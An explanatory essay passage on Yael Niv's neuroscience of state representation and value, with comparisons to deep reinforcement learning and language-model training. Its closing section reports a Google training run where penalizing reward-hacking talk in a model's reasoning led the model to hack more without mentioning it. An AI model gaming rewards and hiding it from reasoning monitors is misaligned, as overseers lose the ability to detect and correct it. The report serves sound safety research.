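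She cites two human experiments without shocks. In one, people guessed how many circles were on a screen, then saw the true number. The number averaged 65 for blue circles and either 35 or 55 for green ones. When the averages were far apart, people learned about the colors separately. When they were close, their guesses for blue moved toward 60, the average of both colors, as if color didn't matter. In the other experiment, a line changed slightly from trial to trial. People remembered the early lines better if there had been one big jump partway through, which suggests the jump started a new memory and protected the old one from the lines that followed.

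### Where the brain may keep track of the state

Suppose a rat has two levers and gets food only for pressing the one it didn't press last time. The levers look the same on every trial. If "facing the levers" is a single state, left and right presses produce food equally often, so the rat can't use their values to choose between them. If the state also includes the last press, the task is easy. In 2014 Robert Wilson, Niv and colleagues proposed that the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain above the eyes, represents states like this, which depend on something the animal can't currently see. In their account, it passes these states to the striatum, which can learn about visible states without its help.

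Nicolas Schuck, Niv and colleagues tested the idea in 2016 by showing people a face and a house overlaid on each other. On each trial, people judged whether the face was young or old. When the age changed, they switched to judging the age of the houses, until that changed too. To do the task, they had to know the category (face or house) and age on both the current trial and the previous one. These four variables have two possible values each, which makes 16 states, and only the current age is visible.

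People made errors on fewer than 5% of trials. The team trained a computer program to recognize the states from patterns of brain activity, and the orbitofrontal cortex was the only region that carried all the hidden parts. More accurate decoding there went with fewer errors. The team found no information there about the trial two back, which was irrelevant to the task. The task had no rewards, so expected reward can't explain the patterns. But the experimenters had explained the rules in advance, so the study shows how the brain may represent a set of states it already knows, but not how it discovers one.

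Many researchers instead think that this region represents the value of expected outcomes. Niv replies that expected reward is often part of what distinguishes one state from another, so value signals should appear there too. This makes her proposal difficult to refute, because a value signal fits both theories. A more useful test is to look for information about the task that value can't explain. Recordings from rats that smelled long sequences of odors showed such information, but they also showed signals of expected reward. The evidence that the region represents more than value is therefore stronger than the evidence that it represents value only as part of the state.

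### How deep networks find their states

A deep network also has to find useful states in its input. Each layer transforms the output of the one below, and training determines what each layer represents. When the network learns from reward, backpropagation adjusts the lower layers along with the final value estimate. If two screens in a game look alike but lead to different rewards, the errors push their representations apart. Details that make no difference to reward tend to have less influence on the value estimate.

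Reward often provides little information, since a player may go thousands of frames without scoring. A network can learn much faster by also predicting what it will see next, because the next frame provides an answer for every pixel. Language models learn this way from text, by predicting the next word or piece of a word, before developers train them with rewards. But prediction also teaches the network about things that don't matter for the task, like leaves moving in the background. Niv raises the same issue for brains, listing as an open question how they combine general knowledge of the world's structure with learning what a task requires.

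Some deep reinforcement-learning systems use a form of attention much like the one in Niv's model, multiplying each feature by a number between 0 and 1. According to *Selective particle attention*, finding the right numbers is hard when rewards are rare and delayed, and the most popular method is self-attention. The network computes three sets of numbers from the input, called queries, keys and values. The better a query matches a key, the more of the corresponding value goes into the output. Self-attention is also central to today's language models. *Selective particle attention* argues that self-attention is better at relating distant parts of an input than at choosing which features matter.

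### Can AI learn from neuroscience?

Niv has long thought that AI could learn from how brains represent states. Gershman and Niv (2010) wrote that standard algorithms learned "pitifully slowly" when there were many stimuli and actions, and proposed that people and animals do better by exploiting the structure of real tasks. According to Abel, she told the NIPS audience in 2017 that AI should aim to solve complex tasks with little data, and suggested using abstraction to make them easy. She also hoped that researchers would soon be able to read state representations out of the brain and learn how it finds them. In a TWIML interview after the talk, she discussed how this might help with transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another.

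Her later work puts more weight on behavior. In *The primacy of behavioral research for understanding the brain* (2021), Niv argues that behavior is often a better guide than neural measurements to what the brain does. She adds that a well-designed behavioral experiment can even constrain theories of how the brain does it more than many difficult and expensive neural studies. The research in this section supports her: the gradual-extinction, circle and line experiments measured only behavior, and they showed more about when a learner should start a new state than the brain imaging did. An AI developer could use such findings without knowing anything about neurons.

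However, many of the ideas came from outside neuroscience. The probability rule for new causes is a standard tool in statistics, and temporal-difference learning came from computer science. Niv also acknowledges that nobody yet knows what algorithm the brain uses to learn its states, so AI researchers can't yet take a finished method from neuroscience.

AI companies have meanwhile made progress by scaling up their models. Kimberly Stachenfeld, a researcher at Google DeepMind and Columbia, is listed alongside Niv on the 2020 workshop panel (NeurIPS, *Panel Discussions*). She told Middlebrooks (2024), in *Kim Stachenfeld on the dance between neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, that machine learning was in "a scale-up mode". Bigger models with more data and computing power improve predictably, so companies can reliably get better systems by spending more. DeepMind's neuroscientists had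 largely moved on to other work, but she thought that their training had given them different ways of thinking about problems, even in projects with little connection to the brain. In a book he discussed on Brain Inspired's *BI 159 Chris Summerfield*, the neuroscientist Chris Summerfield argues that neuroscience and AI still share many ideas, but that their different vocabularies make this hard to see.

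The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is a good test of the argument for scale because it requires much of what Niv studies. It puts a player in unfamiliar games without instructions, and the player has to work out what matters, how the game responds and what the goal is. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's "ARC-AGI-3" (March 2026), humans could solve every game at launch, while leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified the 100% score, and Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize on both scores in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026).

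In 2019 Niv wrote that deep networks couldn't flexibly solve new tasks that called for a different representation of the same input. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on unfamiliar games show that this is no longer a general limit. They also suggest that scale and engineering can achieve a lot without a mechanism copied from the brain, although the difference between the two setups shows that the software around the model also matters. The scores don't show that such models learn from as little data as people do, because the models first train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A fair comparison would also have to count what evolution and childhood contribute to human learning.

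The latent-cause work may be most useful for systems that keep learning after their initial training. Stachenfeld said this continual learning was one of the problems DeepMind's neuroscientists had chosen to work on. An agent that inferred latent causes could store new learning separately when its predictions suddenly failed, and update old learning when the world changed gradually. To win over engineers, it would have to beat an ordinary network with the same computing power and experience.

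## Where values and goals come from

In the worked examples so far, a drop of juice was worth 1 by assumption. A brain has to work out for itself how rewarding juice is, which depends on how thirsty the animal is.

The word "value" is confusing here because people use it for different things. When a smoker who is trying to quit takes in nicotine, it reaches the brain and produces a reward signal. The smell of a friend's cigarette comes to predict that reward, and this learned prediction is value in the reinforcement-learning sense. But the smoker cares about staying healthy. Someone who measured only the reward and the prediction would conclude that the smoker wants to keep smoking.

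### Where rewards come from

The designers of an artificial agent normally choose its reward. DQN learned from changes in an Atari game's score, and its designers counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1, regardless of size. AlphaGo Zero got 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Developers of language models often train a second network to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its output as the reward.

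An animal's brain has to take the state of the body into account. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) reviews experiments in which some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex responded to odors that signaled a particular juice, but responded less once the animal had drunk its fill of that juice. Dopamine release also depends on need. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) simulates data from Cone and colleagues, who found that concentrated salt water triggered dopamine release in rats that were short of salt but not in rats that had enough.

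Homeostatic models capture this by defining reward as the reduction in a need. If a rat is 5 ml short of water, drinking 3 ml brings it 3 ml closer to its target, so the reward is 3. If it is only 1 ml short, the same drink leaves it 2 ml over, so the reward is −1. But the brain's signals are imperfect. For example, rats will work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories.

Niv has studied how mood affects the way people value rewards. In a 2015 experiment with Eran Eldar, a large win or loss in a lottery draw changed how much people with unstable moods valued the slot machines they played next. "A model of mood as integrated advantage" (2022), which she co-authored, describes mood as a running total of recent advantages in which older ones gradually fade. In machine learning, an action's advantage is how much more reward it is expected to bring than the learner would get on average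 in that state.

### The case against a common scale

Hayden and Niv (2021) argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that the brain does not, by default, give each option a number on a single scale and pick the highest. Neuroeconomists, who study how brains choose between goods, often assume that it does. The rest of the title is "(or anywhere else in the brain)", but the claim is narrower than that suggests, because Hayden and Niv accept that the brain may compute such numbers when it needs to.

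They point out that many choices don't require a common scale of value. A very thirsty person will take an orange over a car, and someone who has to get across town will take the car. Neither has to work out how many oranges a car is worth. When options are more alike, people can use shortcuts, such as comparing them on one feature and moving to the next only if the first doesn't settle the choice.

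Suppose someone choosing between two apartments takes the larger one if the rents are within $100 of each other and the cheaper one otherwise.

| Apartment | Rent | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | 400 square feet |
| B | $1,080 | 500 square feet |
| C | $1,160 | 600 square feet |

This person prefers B to A and C to B, because in each pair the rents are close and the preferred apartment is larger. But they prefer A to C because A is $160 cheaper. No single scale can produce this pattern, since C would have to rank above B, B above A, and A above C. People sometimes make circular choices like this.

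Shortcuts can also produce signals that look like value. Possible nest sites for a bee swarm differ in about 20 ways that matter. Each scout checks a site for only three or four of these, and not very accurately, then signals to the other bees how good the site seemed. A researcher who recorded these signals would find that they correlated with site quality, although no bee had worked out a site's overall value.

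Hayden and Niv reinterpret the brain recordings with this in mind. In a 1999 study by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, neurons in a monkey's orbitofrontal cortex responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv think the monkey had already compared the options and the neurons were signaling which one it preferred. They consider this explanation simpler than the possibility that the neurons rescale their firing to fit the range of rewards on offer, as many sensory neurons do. They acknowledge that another study found more stable signals.

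In a 2016 study, Erin Rich and Joni Wallis could tell from orbitofrontal activity which of four amounts of juice a picture stood for. But the neurons might have been representing four different outcomes rather than values on a common scale. Hayden and Niv proposed a stricter test. If the neurons use a common scale, two offers of 0.05 ml should together produce about the same activity as one offer of 0.10 ml, even if the monkey has never seen that pair before. They knew of no one who had tried this.

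### The reply from the recordings

The best evidence on the other side comes from monkeys choosing between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey is equally happy with one drop of grape juice or two drops of apple juice, experimenters infer that a drop of grape is worth twice as much to it. They then look for neurons whose firing follows these values. According to *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020), such experiments found separate groups of neurons for the value of an offer, the juice the monkey chose and the value of the chosen juice. A decision circuit would need these as its input and output.

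*Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (2022) cites electrical stimulation experiments as evidence that the offer values in the orbitofrontal cortex help cause choices. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) found that weak stimulation could disrupt the comparison without changing how much the monkeys valued each offer. Evidence for a common scale also comes from humans. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) describes brain imaging in which activity in part of the orbitofrontal cortex and a neighboring region tracked people's exchange rate between money and seeing attractive faces.

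These results make it hard to dismiss the value signals as a side effect of choosing. But an electrode affects all the neurons around it, including any that represent the identity of the juice or the state of the task. Results from shutting down or damaging the region are also mixed. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports no effect in rats from shutting down one part of it, and *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) describes the wider results as conflicting. The region can clearly influence some choices, but whether it does so with a scale that stays the same from one choice to the next is less clear. The value theory still has prominent supporters, including Rolls in *The Orbitofrontal Cortex* (2025).

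Hayden and Niv's argument may seem odd because most of Niv's own models contain a quantity called value. But they distinguish r, the worth of a single reward, from the learned value V, and their argument is against r as an economist would define it. They concede that adding different rewards to get V requires some common scale, but say the numbers need not be as consistent as economic theory requires.

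The standard dopamine account could still be right. In actor-critic learning, the critic stores values for states while the actor stores only tendencies to act, so no part of the system has to store a value for each action. But even if choice doesn't require a common scale, learning does, because the critic has to put juice and pain on one scale to compute its errors.

Niv's model of how people learn which features matter is harder to reconcile with Hayden and Niv's paper because it predicts choices by comparing the values of stimuli. The model could still describe people's choices well without describing the steps the brain takes. Hayden and Niv allow the same for economics, using Milton Friedman's example of a billiards player who shoots as if they knew geometry.

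### Learning a policy without storing action values

In *Value-free reinforcement learning*, Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021) propose that animals may adjust their policy directly from outcomes. They argue that this is simpler than learning a value for every action and explains some findings better. Computer scientists call such algorithms policy-gradient methods because the algorithms estimate which small change to the policy would increase reward (the gradient) and then make that change.

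Suppose a rat can press a left or a right lever. The learner stores a preference for each, L and R, and turns them into a probability:

P(left) = e^L / (e^L + e^R)

Both preferences start at 0, so P(left) is 0.5. The rat presses left and gets a reward of 1. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, then makes these changes:

L ← L + α × reward × (1 − P(left))

R ← R − α × reward × P(right)

With α = 0.1, L rises to 0.05 and R falls to −0.05, so the rat has about a 52.5% chance of pressing left next time. These preferences aren't estimates of reward, and adding 10 to both would leave the policy the same.

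Hayden and Niv give an example of how much information this kind of learning can lose. If four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, an actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always takes the third action, which is one of the two best, but its weights don't show that the fourth is just as good or that the second is better than the first.

People sometimes choose as if they had learned a policy rather than values. In a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, participants learned which of two options won more often and which of two others lost less often. They later chose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones. They tended to pick the better losing option, although it sometimes lost and the other sometimes won. A policy learner would do the same because it had learned to choose that option and avoid the other. But Palminteri's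 team explained the result with values that people learn relative to each context, so the result doesn't rule out value learning.

Mouse data give more direct support. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (2023) compared two models of how nine mice learned to prepare for and collect a reward. A REINFORCE-type model fitted their learning better than a value-learning model with the same number of adjustable parameters.

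Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, object that policy-gradient learning isn't really free of value. Suppose the rat has to press a lever and then walk to a feeder. The press brings no immediate reward, so an update based only on immediate reward would never strengthen it. The learner has to use the total reward that follows the press, which is an estimate of the action's value. REINFORCE uses this estimate once and then discards it. This role of value is hard to see in many experiments because each trial has only one choice with an immediate outcome, which makes reward and value the same.

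Avoiding stored values also has a drawback, because basic REINFORCE has to keep a whole sequence of states and actions in memory until the total reward is available, while a temporal-difference learner can update after every step. Fox and Loewenstein are right that value remains part of the learning, but an animal could still choose without looking up a value for each action. Many brain-recording studies assume that it does look up these values.

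Machine-learning engineers face similar trade-offs. With REINFORCE, a small reward still strengthens the action that led to it, so programmers usually subtract a baseline and update the policy by how much better or worse the outcome was. Actor-critic methods use the critic's value estimate as the baseline. Group relative policy optimization, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training language models, does without a critic. It samples several answers to the same question and uses their average score. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so training makes the first answer more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and the others less likely, with a weight of −0.25 each. (The original method also rescales these numbers.)

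### A dopamine signal for repeating actions

The learners in Bennett and colleagues' proposal still need reward. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports a dopamine signal in mice that is value-free in a stronger sense, because it doesn't depend on reward at all. The signal, found in the tail (rear) of the striatum, seems to represent an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action the animal takes and how strongly that action was predicted.

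A mouse started each trial by poking its nose into a central port, which played a burst of overlapping tones. It then went left or right for water, depending on whether the tones were mostly low or mostly high. Suppose a mouse has learned to go right after 80% of high sounds. If it goes right after another high sound, the action prediction error is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, whether or not it gets water.

Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when a mouse turned toward the side opposite the recording. This increase shrank as the mice learned the task and was smaller when a mouse repeated its last choice for the same sound. It grew when the team replaced a familiar sound with white noise, because the mice had not yet linked that noise to a movement. Unexpectedly large or small rewards made no significant difference. In the ventral striatum, by contrast, dopamine behaved like a reward prediction error.

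The team then stimulated dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice made a choice. Over a session, the mice became more likely to make that choice, but the stimulation didn't change their choice on the trial when it occurred. Mice also didn't seek out a place where they had received it, so the stimulation apparently taught them to repeat an action without making the action feel rewarding.

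Repetition alone can't solve the task. In the team's computer model, a learner with only action prediction errors kept choosing at random because it had only random choices to repeat. A learner with reward prediction errors solved the task, and one with both solved it faster. The combined learner finds the right actions through reward, and repetition then strengthens them. The mice fit this pattern: switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, but it increasingly affected choices once the mice were getting more than about 65% of trials right.

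The signal probably isn't the only one in this region. Task events accounted for a median of only 5.5% of the variation in the tail recordings, compared with 31% in the ventral striatum. Dopamine in the tail also responds to threats, and the team suggests that separate groups of neurons may be responsible. Still, the stimulation results are good evidence that dopamine can strengthen a habit directly. They also suggest how an action can outlast the goal that produced it, since learning from repetition doesn't depend on whether the animal still wants the outcome.

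### A comparison from AI training

Hayden and Niv don't discuss what goals AI should have or how to make it safe. The following comparison, which isn't Niv's, shows how a reward can differ from what its designers care about.

In October 2026 Google described a training run that penalized a model's written reasoning for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features of the model's solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in step with those features, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

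The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. Google also looked at a comparable run in which the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. The mentions stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The developers cared about whether the model took shortcuts, but the model could reduce the penalty by not writing about them.
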